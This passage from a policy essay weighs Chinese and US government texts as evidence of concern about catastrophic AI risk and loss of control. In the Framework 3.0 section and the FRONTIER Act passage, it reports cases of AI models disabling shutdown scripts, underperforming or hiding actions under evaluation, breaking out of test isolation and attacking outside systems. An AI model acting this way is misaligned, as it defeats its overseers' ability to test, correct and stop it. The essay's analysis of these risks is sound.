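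The Framework is guidance that companies don't have to follow, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising them, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law. He said this in a state television interview reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). This gives the Framework some practical weight, since companies in China want to stay on good terms with the CAC.

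Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that updating the Framework every year also helps the CAC keep its influence over AI policy. The CAC would probably want that influence even if it weren't worried about AI risk, so the existence of three editions is weak evidence of worry. The changes between them are more informative.

### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

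The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists AI risks in 26 entries. Two clearly describe catastrophic risks, and a third, on cyberattacks, might. Most of the others cover problems such as bias, data leaks and illegal content.

The entry on weapons is as direct as anything in the American documents that Siddiqui and colleagues collected. It warns that, with AI's help, people without specialist knowledge could much more easily "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" missiles and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. To reduce this risk, TC260 recommended that developers keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training sets and get better at tracing how people use their systems. The committee also proposed registering AI systems above an unspecified threshold of computing and reasoning capacity.

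TC260 put loss of control last of its 26 entries, under "ethical risks", just after AI's effect on traditional views of employment, fertility and education. It described a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and attempts "to seize control from humans". According to The Straits Times, the committee wrote in the Chinese text only that this could not be ruled out. Its remedies for ethical risks were to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, and to equip AI in government, critical infrastructure and public safety with emergency controls. Neither measure would do much about a model that had already copied itself to someone else's servers. None of the 26 entries mentioned a model that deceives its testers, refuses to shut down or improves its own design.

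TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. It adds a scenario in which AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. More significantly, the committee added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to the principles at the front of the document. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary later published on the CAC's website described this principle as a guard against threats to human survival and spoke of AI "breaking loose". SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* says that version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes a move from a static list of dangers to managing them over a system's whole life.

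Within a year, loss of control had risen from the bottom of a list to a guiding principle. Other state bodies gave it less priority. In November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report that ranked governance problems by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It put loss of control over human-level AI at "medium-low priority", because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. That view is coherent, and many American officials would have shared it, but it shows that CAICT didn't consider the problem urgent. The report didn't discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, even though CAICT's president had previously stressed it.

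In the same month, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report that went much further. Its roughly forty contributors, some of them foreign, wrote about risks to human survival and proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting the deployment of models. Yet the official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety, as AI Safety in China points out.

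### Version 3.0: from science fiction to engineering fault

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds behaviour that departs from expectations to its list of flaws inherent in AI models, which also includes invented facts and weak safety training. The framework says that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around security measures. The model may also deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. The framework attributes this behaviour to models pursuing their assigned goals too single-mindedly, rather than to self-awareness. Many AI safety researchers in the West explain the problem in roughly the same way.

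A box beside the entry gives examples from industry reports:

- Some models told to shut down kept working, and edited or disabled the shutdown script to do so.
- Some models that noticed they were under evaluation deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better result.
- Models trying to raise their test scores exploited flaws in the test environment, broke out of isolation and intruded into real external systems.

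TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges both people's ability to control and interrupt AI and the validity of safety tests. It is important for a regulator to accept the last point, because a test is of little use if the model can tell that it is being tested. But the committee took its cases from published reports rather than its own experiments, and they were familiar to anyone who followed AI news in 2026. The cases show that the committee was paying attention, but they are somewhat weaker evidence that it was alarmed.

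The section on cyberattacks similarly warns that an agent with a legitimate task might form the intention to attack, carry out the attack by itself and, in severe cases, cause a widespread incident without warning.

In the preface, TC260 writes that AI is already showing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make themselves more capable. It warns that the speed and direction of this process might exceed humans' ability to predict and control it, and says this possibility "demands attention and vigilance", in the English version MIRI quotes. TC260 states the concern clearly, though that is easy to do in a preface.

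The opening principles are more revealing because they address safety and growth in the same sentence. In it, TC260 calls innovative development the "first priority" and undertakes to study shared international norms for dealing with AI's "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险), a term missing from the principles of version 1.0. MIRI's memo doesn't mention the priority given to development. TC260 also calls preventing risk the "starting point and end goal" of governance, as it did in version 1.0, so both commitments have been there from the beginning. One change favours safety. Version 1.0 promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and version 3.0 adds threats to human survival and development.

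Some of the new wording adds little evidence of concern. The principle on preventing loss of control calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control, but Xi had used almost exactly those words in Shanghai two months earlier. The entries on deception and refused shutdown are better evidence, because following Xi's speech didn't require that much detail.

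The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), needs the same care as *anquan*. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of it for AI in the Chinese literature. The word can mean that a machine stops working as intended or that people can no longer manage it. TC260 uses it broadly, and in version 3.0 it covers a single robot that goes wrong in an automated warehouse. The more worrying entry, on models that disable their own shutdown scripts, doesn't contain the word, so a search for *shikong* would miss it.

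### What TC260 wants done about it

Under version 3.0, authorities and companies are to grade each system by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, and choose safety measures to match. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a researcher at the state cyberspace academy that helped draft the document described a system of company self-assessment, third-party checks, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. Companies should build safety into every stage from design to retirement, and should be able to detect, locate and deal with failures. TC260 also attached a nine-page framework for managing the risks of agents. The CAC had already listed "operational loss of control" as a risk in joint guidelines on agents that May.

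In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, admitted that China still lacked regular specialist testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails. His centre helped to draft version 3.0 of the Framework, so its drafters knew that some of the checks they were recommending hardly existed yet.

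TC260 also acknowledged that people can remove or weaken an open-source model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can then repair every copy. It said this even though the government promotes China's open-source models, which Premier Li had praised six months earlier. Before discussing the faults of open models, the committee noted that the makers of closed models design the safeguards alone and that outsiders can't easily audit them.

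The regulatory method still leans towards growth. TC260 recommends "sandbox" supervision, in which regulators let companies try out new technology under controlled conditions, to leave room for mistakes and correction. This is sensible for most products but poorly suited to catastrophic risks, because some of those mistakes can't be corrected. A good deal therefore depends on how well the controls contain any harm.

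### Scoring the texts

The table applies five of the six tests.

| Text | Specificity | Seniority | Binding force | Audience | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15th Five-Year Plan | Names no catastrophe | Highest | Steers officials, not companies directly | Mainly domestic | Runs to 2030 |
| National Emergency Response Plan | Lists AI beside disasters | High | Guides officials' preparations | Domestic | Standing plan |
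| Arms control white paper | AI and chemicals only | High | None | Largely foreign | One statement |
| CAC press remarks | Loss of control clear, biology vague | Bureau deputy | None | Domestic | One statement |
| Framework, 1.0 to 3.0 | Weapons from 1.0; deception and refused shutdown in 3.0 | Technical committee under the CAC | None, but a yardstick for regulators | Both | Three editions |

All of them do badly on the sixth test, cost, because issuing a warning has almost no downside for its author. The remark about open models is a small exception, because critics of a favoured policy can quote it.

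The strongest evidence that the Framework reflects real concern is that the concern has lasted. TC260 cut chemical and biological weapons from a draft standard in 2024, but over the following two years its language on loss of control became stronger and more exact. It is harder to judge whom the Framework was written for. Version 3.0 includes a full English translation, and TC260 wrote version 1.0 partly to implement a Chinese diplomatic initiative on AI governance, so the committee had foreign readers in mind. But it also wrote pages of instructions for Chinese developers, which suggests that impressing foreigners was not its only aim.

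A regulator that worries about losing control of AI might be two or three times as likely to publish Version 3.0 as one that doesn't, so the document is some evidence that TC260 and the CAC have this worry. It is weaker evidence about the Politburo, whose members could have approved of the document, or never read it, without sharing the worry. The evidence about the Politburo would be much stronger if the State Council, or the report to the next Party Congress, were as explicit as TC260 about models that deceive their testers.

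## How much of the US government's concern survived the policy change of 2025?

Since January 2025, the White House has written less about runaway AI but has kept much of its earlier language about weapons. TC260 has written more about runaway AI in each edition of its Framework.

### What Biden's 2023 order required

President Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. Its key term is "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that poses a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model with safeguards still met this definition. The order gives three examples of serious risk: a model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate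 powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Companies developing these models had to report to the Commerce Department under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. They had to disclose their training plans, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected those weights, and the results of their safety tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on testing. Until it did, companies had to include any results from tests related to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-replication by the model.

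The duty initially covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, which suggests that the drafters were especially worried about engineered pathogens. Owners also had to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, which at full speed would reach the main threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days.

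Biden also told the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. He told the Department of Homeland Security to study the same dangers and recommend how to regulate the models that posed them. Agencies that funded biological research had to require grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders for dangerous sequences.

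The order scores well on most of the six tests. It named catastrophic risks, came from the president, bound companies and was addressed to Americans. But its reporting duty gave officials information but no power to stop a model. It also gave loss of control much less space than weapons, with only one clause in a definition and one item in a list of test results. Much of the rest was about jobs, civil rights, privacy and other matters.

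### Revocation and review

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The revocation was item (ggg) of a longer order, after more than 50 other items, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. The revocation ended a binding duty, which matters a great deal for policy. But new presidents often cancel their predecessors' orders in bulk, so it is weak evidence of what Trump's officials thought about catastrophic AI risk.

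Three days later Trump signed a replacement order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order mentions no danger from AI. It required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order, to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered AI dominance, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

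The review makes the resulting plan unusually good evidence of which concerns survived. Officials were told to look for Biden policies to discard and had about six months to do it, so if a concern about catastrophe reappeared in the plan, somebody had probably decided it was worth keeping.

### What the AI Action Plan kept

The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July under the heading "Winning the Race", is mostly about removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. In September Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, said in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* that the measure of winning was "market share". A race for market share has much lower stakes than the race for lasting dominance that alarmed some of Biden's officials.

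Near the end, however, the plan has two pages on catastrophic misuse. The first warns that the most powerful models may soon pose new national-security risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It puts CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, in charge of working with developers to test frontier models for these risks. It also tells agencies to recruit leading AI researchers to keep the testing up to date.

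The plan justifies this testing partly on competitive grounds. It argues that because America leads in AI, dangers found in American models are a preview of what its adversaries will soon have. A government that cared only about military rivalry would want that preview too, so the testing is somewhat weaker evidence of worry about catastrophe than it first appears.

The 2025 plan's page on biosecurity, which warns that AI could help malicious actors synthesise harmful pathogens, is harder to explain by rivalry. The plan recommends that every institution with federal research funding use DNA suppliers that screen both orders and customers. Biden's order would have accepted a supplier's attestation that it followed the rules. The 2025 plan asks for enforcement mechanisms because voluntary attestation isn't enough, so on this point Trump's officials proposed something stricter than Biden had,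 though neither version covers privately funded laboratories.

Suppose officials who feared engineered pathogens had an 80% chance of keeping and strengthening this policy, and officials who didn't had a 30% chance, since it is easy to adopt and sounds tough. Keeping and strengthening it would then be about 2.7 times as likely if officials were worried, which raises the probability that they were from 50% to 73%. The policy was still only a recommendation, and enforcing it would be stronger evidence of worry.

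### What the plan left out

Neither the reporting duty nor the computing thresholds returned in any form. The plan reused the list of weapons from Biden's order. It could easily have reused the order's wording on models that deceive their overseers or replicate themselves, but its pages on frontier-model risk do not mention such models.

The section of the White House plan that comes closest to addressing loss of control covers interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control and robustness. It acknowledges that people poorly understand how frontier systems work internally and can't easily predict their behaviour, and it proposes a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. AI safety researchers often use "control" to mean methods for keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. The plan doesn't define the word, and the problem it describes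 is that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. An army would want predictable weapons whether or not it feared a machine takeover. The research might still reduce the risk of a takeover, but funding it to make AI usable in defence is weak evidence that the government worries about that risk.

The introduction does include a promise to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks", which could include almost anything. A section on incident response calls for plans in case AI systems fail and disrupt critical services. Both passages are about as ambiguous as the AI entry in China's National Emergency Response Plan, so a reader who discounts one country's language should also discount the other's.

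The plan also encourages developers to publish their models' weights. Its section on open models lists several benefits and no dangers. Biden's order had warned that users could remove the safeguards from such models, and TC260's Framework gives the same warning today.

The White House told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. It did not list weapons or loss of control among the topics to remove. The administration's hostility to "AI safety" in 2025 was therefore partly hostility to other topics that had been grouped under that label. The Chinese term *anquan* is similarly broad, covering both pathogens and forbidden opinions.

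### From the Action Plan to the 2026 framework

In December 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which led to proposals for Congress the following March. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains that these proposals were for new laws, whereas earlier White House documents had set out strategy.

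The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes 27 main recommendations, of which one concerns frontier models. It asks Congress to ensure that security agencies can understand these models and "any associated national security considerations". It doesn't name any weapon or pathogen, or mention loss of control. The White House also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and to stop states from regulating its development.

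CAISI didn't need a new law to keep testing models, which may explain why the White House was brief and didn't repeat the Action Plan's warnings. But its list of the laws it most wanted included none that would require developers to look for catastrophic risks.

The Pentagon took the opposite position, and more explicitly. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a memo of 9 January 2026 from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend, so Hegseth was acknowledging a risk related to loss of control and accepting it. That sentence is much more likely to come from an official who isn't especially frightened of misaligned AI, though a frightened one could write it if he feared losing a war more.

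By mid-2026, the executive branch still named misuse as a concern, though its list had narrowed in places. An order that Trump signed in June defines the models it covers by their cyber abilities, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. On 29 September, the White House followed it with an order on "super intelligence" and an agreement with companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Some people see "super intelligence" as a prize rather than a danger, so the label by itself is weak evidence that the White House fears it.

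### Congress as a separate voice

In June 2025 a witness told a House committee on competition with China that there were two AI races. One was for commercial and military advantage, and for that he recommended deregulation. The other was toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and he thought no country could win it. He suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing and perhaps a treaty, if each side could verify that the other was complying. The committee may not have agreed with him, but his testimony shows that someone can want less regulation of ordinary AI and still be greatly alarmed about superintelligence. A government document that favors deregulation therefore doesn't necessarily show indifference to catastrophic risk.

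Six months later Congress put a related concern into law. The annual defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), requires the committee to prepare for systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. Among other things, they must propose safeguards to preserve human decision-making and assess whether people can override the AI. Their report is due by 31 January 2027.

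This requirement is a better sign of concern about loss of control than anything in the Action Plan, since a majority in both houses had to accept it. But the committee must also plan how to adopt advanced AI and study how adversaries might use it, and a Pentagon that only wanted to have advanced AI first would need both. Congress also committed little to the committee. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it came with no dedicated staff or budget and might meet only three or four times before reporting. The deadline for creating it was 1 April 2026, but by 30 June there was no public sign that it existed. The law didn't require the Pentagon to announce it, so it may have been created without public notice.

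Other proposals are far more ambitious but have made much less progress. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would make the largest developers publish safety plans and submit to outside assessment. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would set fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after OpenAI agents escaped a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed to add containment rules to the bill.

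The same incident featured in the announcement of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. The sponsors, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, summarise the bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and AI able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". Advanced development would pause until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and US policy would be to seek a worldwide prohibition. No official American or Chinese text discussed so far shows more concern about loss of control. But the bill represents only its sponsors' views, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how many colleagues would support it. The bill's first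 definition is also loose enough for opponents to argue that it covers models already on sale.

The table shows how far the main measures have progressed. Most entries come from the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selection of bills by the law firm Steptoe, last updated on 3 August.

| Measure | What it says about catastrophic risk | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 defence act, section 1535 | Pentagon must plan for general AI and human override | Law |
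| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act | Yearly review of how terrorists use generative AI | Passed the House, November 2025 |
| 2027 defence bill | Rules on autonomous weapons and on reporting AI incidents inside the Pentagon | Passed the House, July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Power to suspend models that pose imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced by August 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must be able to shut their systems down | Introduced by August 2026 |
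| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of high-risk models must report incidents within seven days | Introduced by August 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban, pause and new regulator | Not law |

As late as mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's version of the defence bill with a Senate committee's. The only bill Steptoe lists as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, deals with sexual images published without consent.

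A member of Congress can introduce a bill without persuading anyone else to vote for it. Bills that have only been introduced are therefore comparable to the proposals individuals made at China's Two Sessions, such as Miao Wei's for an emergency system. The FRONTIER Act is somewhat stronger evidence because it has bipartisan sponsors. Even so, if these bills count as the US government's view, Miao's proposal has to count as the Chinese government's.

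### Matching the documents by rank

The Action Plan is the closest American counterpart to the 15th Five-Year Plan. TC260's counterpart is NIST, which houses CAISI, so the table compares the Framework with the Action Plan's instructions to NIST and CAISI.

| Test | National plans | Standards bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | US names weapons and pathogens; China names no catastrophe | Both cover weapons; only TC260 names deception and refused shutdown |
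| Seniority | China's is higher, with collective approval by the leadership; three presidential advisers signed the US plan | Similar |
| Binding force | Both steer officials, not companies | Neither binds companies, but Chinese regulators can use the Framework as a yardstick |
| Cost | Small in the US, from DNA screening; none visible in China | Small in both, though testing models costs more than describing risks |
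| Audience | Mainly domestic in both | Domestic in the US; domestic and foreign in China |
| Duration | China's runs to 2030; a new president can drop the US plan | TC260 has built on its text for three editions; the White House rewrote NIST's task in 2025 |

The American plan is better evidence of worry about misuse than China's Five-Year Plan, which never mentions pathogens. China's plan ranks higher and runs longer, until 2030, but that only strengthens the evidence for concerns that the text expresses. The comparison is a little unfair to Beijing, because a plan for an entire country has less room for AI than a document only about AI. However, the White House's March 2026 framework is also only about AI, and it is almost as vague as the Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in the same month.

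Neither national plan addresses loss of control. I would be inconsistent if I counted this against only one of them, and the Action Plan's omission should count slightly more because it had more space for the subject. Suppose worried officials would have left loss of control out of the Action Plan 40% of the time and unworried ones 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.44, compared with the 0.56 suggested earlier for the Five-Year Plan's omission of catastrophe in general.

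TC260's 2024 passage on weapons says AI could help non-experts "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" them. Biden's order had used the same four verbs in the same sequence, also about non-experts, about ten months earlier, so TC260's drafters or translators probably borrowed the wording. Copying a sentence takes less conviction than working out a danger independently, so the passage is weaker evidence of Chinese worry than its precision suggests. The entries on deception and shutdown in version 3.0 have no comparable passage in Biden's order, whose definition of dangerous models mentions deception only in a clause and doesn't mention shutdown.

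Military documents are harder to compare fairly. China's arms control white paper calls for human control over weapons, while Hegseth accepts imperfect alignment in his memo for the sake of speed. But the white paper is largely for foreign readers, and the memo was for the Pentagon. If a Chinese general has written something similar to his own staff, outsiders are unlikely to have seen it, so the contrast is weak evidence that Beijing is more concerned.

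### Would the symmetry argument have held in 2024?

The parity version of the claim would have been false in 2024. For most of that year, the United States had a presidential order that required companies to report on weapons, deception and self-replication. China had no equally specific policy of similar rank. TC260 did not publish the first edition of its Framework until September, and it listed loss of control last. The consistency version could still have been true by a low standard, under which both governments counted as worried.

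As of late 2026, whether China's government is as worried as the US government depends on the risk. US national plans still show more concern about misuse than China's do, although the gap has narrowed since the US reporting duty ended. On loss of control, the documents come much closer to showing equal concern. TC260's Framework is more explicit about this risk than the Action Plan or the March 2026 framework. The best American text on it is a statute about a Pentagon committee that had left no public trace by the summer. It is debatable whether the statute or TC260's Framework deserves more weight, because Congress far outranks TC260 but said much less.

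The two governments reached parity because both changed their positions. If Biden's order were still in force, the later editions of TC260's Framework would have narrowed the gap on loss of control but not closed it, because the Framework is voluntary and the order was binding. A future president could restore the reporting duty as quickly as Trump revoked it, and the gap would probably reopen unless Beijing had by then made TC260's warnings binding.

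## What have Xi, Trump and their senior officials said?

China's most explicit text on loss of control comes from TC260, which ranks far below the Politburo. But Xi has said something similar himself, though apparently not in public before July 2026. Trump talks about AI more loosely. In the autumn of 2026 he compared warnings of AI doom to a hoax and also told audiences that "we have to be careful".

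### Xi to the Party

Xi's remarks to the Politburo are harder to dismiss as diplomacy than his remarks to foreigners. On 25 April 2025 he chaired its study session on AI, the first since October 2018. According to the state media summary translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he said that AI brings unprecedented opportunity and "unprecedented risks and challenges". He called for faster work on laws and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. His remarks on risk take up one of the six paragraphs that report his speech, and most of the rest is about chips, data, funding and industrial use.

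In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that Chinese leaders had never before called AI's risks unprecedented, and that safety usually gets only a sentence or two in such summaries. They added that Xi gave no concrete example of a risk. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how closely the message matched earlier ones. The summary doesn't mention large language models or artificial general intelligence, and the expert invited to lecture specialised in computer vision and pattern recognition. If the leadership were alarmed about runaway AI, it would probably have wanted to hear from someone who worked on it.

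Even the promise to keep AI "controllable" (可控) is ambiguous. The Chinese text beside the translation in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* uses the word twice, first for chips and software that China can build without depending on foreigners, and then for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". Only the second use could refer to the risk of machines escaping human control.

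Xi may have been more direct in January 2026, at a Politburo session on future industries. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* about a later speech, says he warned of loss of control at the session while discussing future technologies in general. But the official summary, in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, contains only a call to "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险). If Arcesati is right, the summary omitted a warning that Xi gave to China's top leaders, and that warning would be better evidence of worry than anything he has said to foreigners.

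On 8 July 2026 Xi told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". In *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks*, Trivium China (2026) interpreted this as a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". That may be right, but the phrase could refer to job losses just as easily as to mass death.

### "Forestall loss of control"

Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in front of foreign guests and a national audience. The second of his four points was about safety. He again asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, this time to ensure that AI is "always under human control", according to the English text, *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026). Near the end he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

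Arcesati calls this his first known mention of loss of control (失控) specific to AI. She also noticed that he distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which might mean he worries about flaws in the models as well as how people use them. She still doubts that China's leaders share Western researchers' concern about misaligned AI. She thought an essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal treated human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI.

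Xi also used the speech for other purposes. Straight after promising human control of AI, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase China often uses to complain about American restrictions on technology. He also launched a new international AI organisation, offered training to developing countries and encouraged open-source AI.

In the same DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests that the tone changed because Chinese models are now close to the frontier. While they lagged, officials in Beijing treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. China now has more reason to look responsible to foreign customers and governments, but also more reason to worry, since a dangerous model could be Chinese. The timing therefore doesn't show which motive matters more. A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems fair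 for the speech, because many unworried leaders would have promised safe AI to that audience, but fewer would have mentioned loss of control.

China had already called for human control of AI in July 2023, when Zhang Jun, then its ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" (quoted by MIRI). An ambassador ranks far below Xi, but the statement shows that Beijing didn't invent its language about human control to contrast with Trump.

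### Trump on "bad elements"

In May 2026 Trump declined to sign an order on AI because he didn't want to endanger America's lead. In July he said of guardrails that he wanted "as little as possible". His later remarks included these:

- **22 September, UN General Assembly.** He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and promised to "encourage it, not rein it in", as Walker (2026) reports in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. He compared warnings that AI will kill everyone to the "hoax" of climate change, but also called AI "amazing, but we have to be careful".
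- **24 September, social media.** A few hours before receiving Xi, he wrote: "Our guardrail is the DOJ!"
- **19 November, Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.** AI was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", which people had to manage very carefully, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). In almost the next breath he opposed "any form of robust regulation".
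- **4 December, on AI's new official name.** "Sometimes it might be too super," he said, in a remark that Giella (2026) quotes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

Trump consistently opposes regulation, but his view of whether AI is dangerous changes. He tells people to be careful in September, November and December but never says of what, and he might easily say this without fearing anything in particular. "Bad elements" could mean engineered pathogens or fake videos.

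The remark about the Justice Department is more informative because it includes a remedy. Prosecutors can punish fraud or hacking, and the threat of prison may deter some would-be attackers. But prosecutors mostly act after the harm is done, and the threat of a trial can't deter a model that has escaped its developer's control. The Justice Department could therefore seem a sensible guardrail to someone who thought of AI mainly as a tool for criminals, but someone worried about loss of control would want a safeguard that works earlier.

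His remarks are also a poor guide to what his government does. In June he had signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which says that advanced AI creates "new national security considerations" requiring coordinated action, but also criticizes "overly burdensome regulation". Three months later Bessent made his proposal to Beijing on AI incidents. Readers would not have expected either step from Trump's word "hoax", and he was promising to block the rules they would have expected from "careful".

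### Was leaving AI alone "China's position also"?

Trump posted on 24 September that leaving AI alone was "China's position also". The day's talks had not begun, so he can't have been reporting what Xi told him there. He may have been referring to earlier conversations. Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week, and outsiders don't know everything they discussed.

Xi's public remarks don't support the claim that he would leave AI where it is. In *Full text: Xi's remarks at arrival ceremony at the White House* (2026), the official English version, he said that both countries had the capability and responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good" and keep its development "always under human control". The Chinese text carried by 第一财经 is slightly stronger, because in place of "manage" it uses 管控, which combines the characters for managing and controlling. In the talks that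 followed, he proposed that the two countries discuss AI's risks and work together to prevent its "misuse and abuse", according to the state news agency's account in Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Two months earlier, in Shanghai, he had asked for new laws.

Roytburg notes that Xi's phrase about human control closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before. But Xi had already used it in Shanghai in July, so he may not have borrowed it for the occasion.

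Trump's claim is more defensible if leaving AI "where it is" means only refusing a joint slowdown. The two leaders' public positions on that are close. Xi has not called for slowing AI development, and his Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's proposal to do so by complaining about "fearmongering". But Trump used his claim to dismiss guardrails in general, and Xi has repeatedly asked for some. Trump's post is therefore not enough evidence that China will not restrain its AI.

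Xi sounded most like Trump in Shenzhen, where he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the digital economy and AI are "the engines of innovation-driven growth". Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Xi also called there for AI to remain under human control.

### Why "super intelligence" is not a warning

Researchers' most serious warnings are often about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities. Since late September 2026 the White House has used "super intelligence", or SI, much more broadly. Giella reports that Trump's order gives the term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so it would include a program that recommends films.

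Trump's reasons for the change had nothing to do with danger. He told the UN that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", and he had already polled his followers on a new name. "Superior intelligence" won at least one poll. The order speaks of "limitless opportunities". An administration that feared superintelligence would be no more likely to give every chatbot that name, and might well be less likely, because it would then have no separate word for what it feared. The new name is therefore not evidence that the administration is worried, and may even be evidence against it.

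It also makes American documents harder to search. Recent guidance from a "Super Intelligence Task Force" is about corporate compliance, though the name suggests preparation for AI that escapes human control. Counting "super intelligence" in federal documents from now on would mislead in the same way as counting *anquan* in Chinese ones. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, expects Congress to keep the term for models that meet or nearly meet the old standard, so it may mean different things in Congress and the White House.

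Officials who say "SI" are mostly showing that they follow the president. On 8 October Trump called anyone who still said "AI" "THE ENEMY", although the White House was still using the term, as Scribner (2026) pointed out in *Trump: Anyone saying "AI" is "THE ENEMY!"*. Saying "SI" is close to *biaotai*, the Chinese practice of publicly declaring support for the leadership's position, and is equally weak evidence of what an official believes.

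### The deputies

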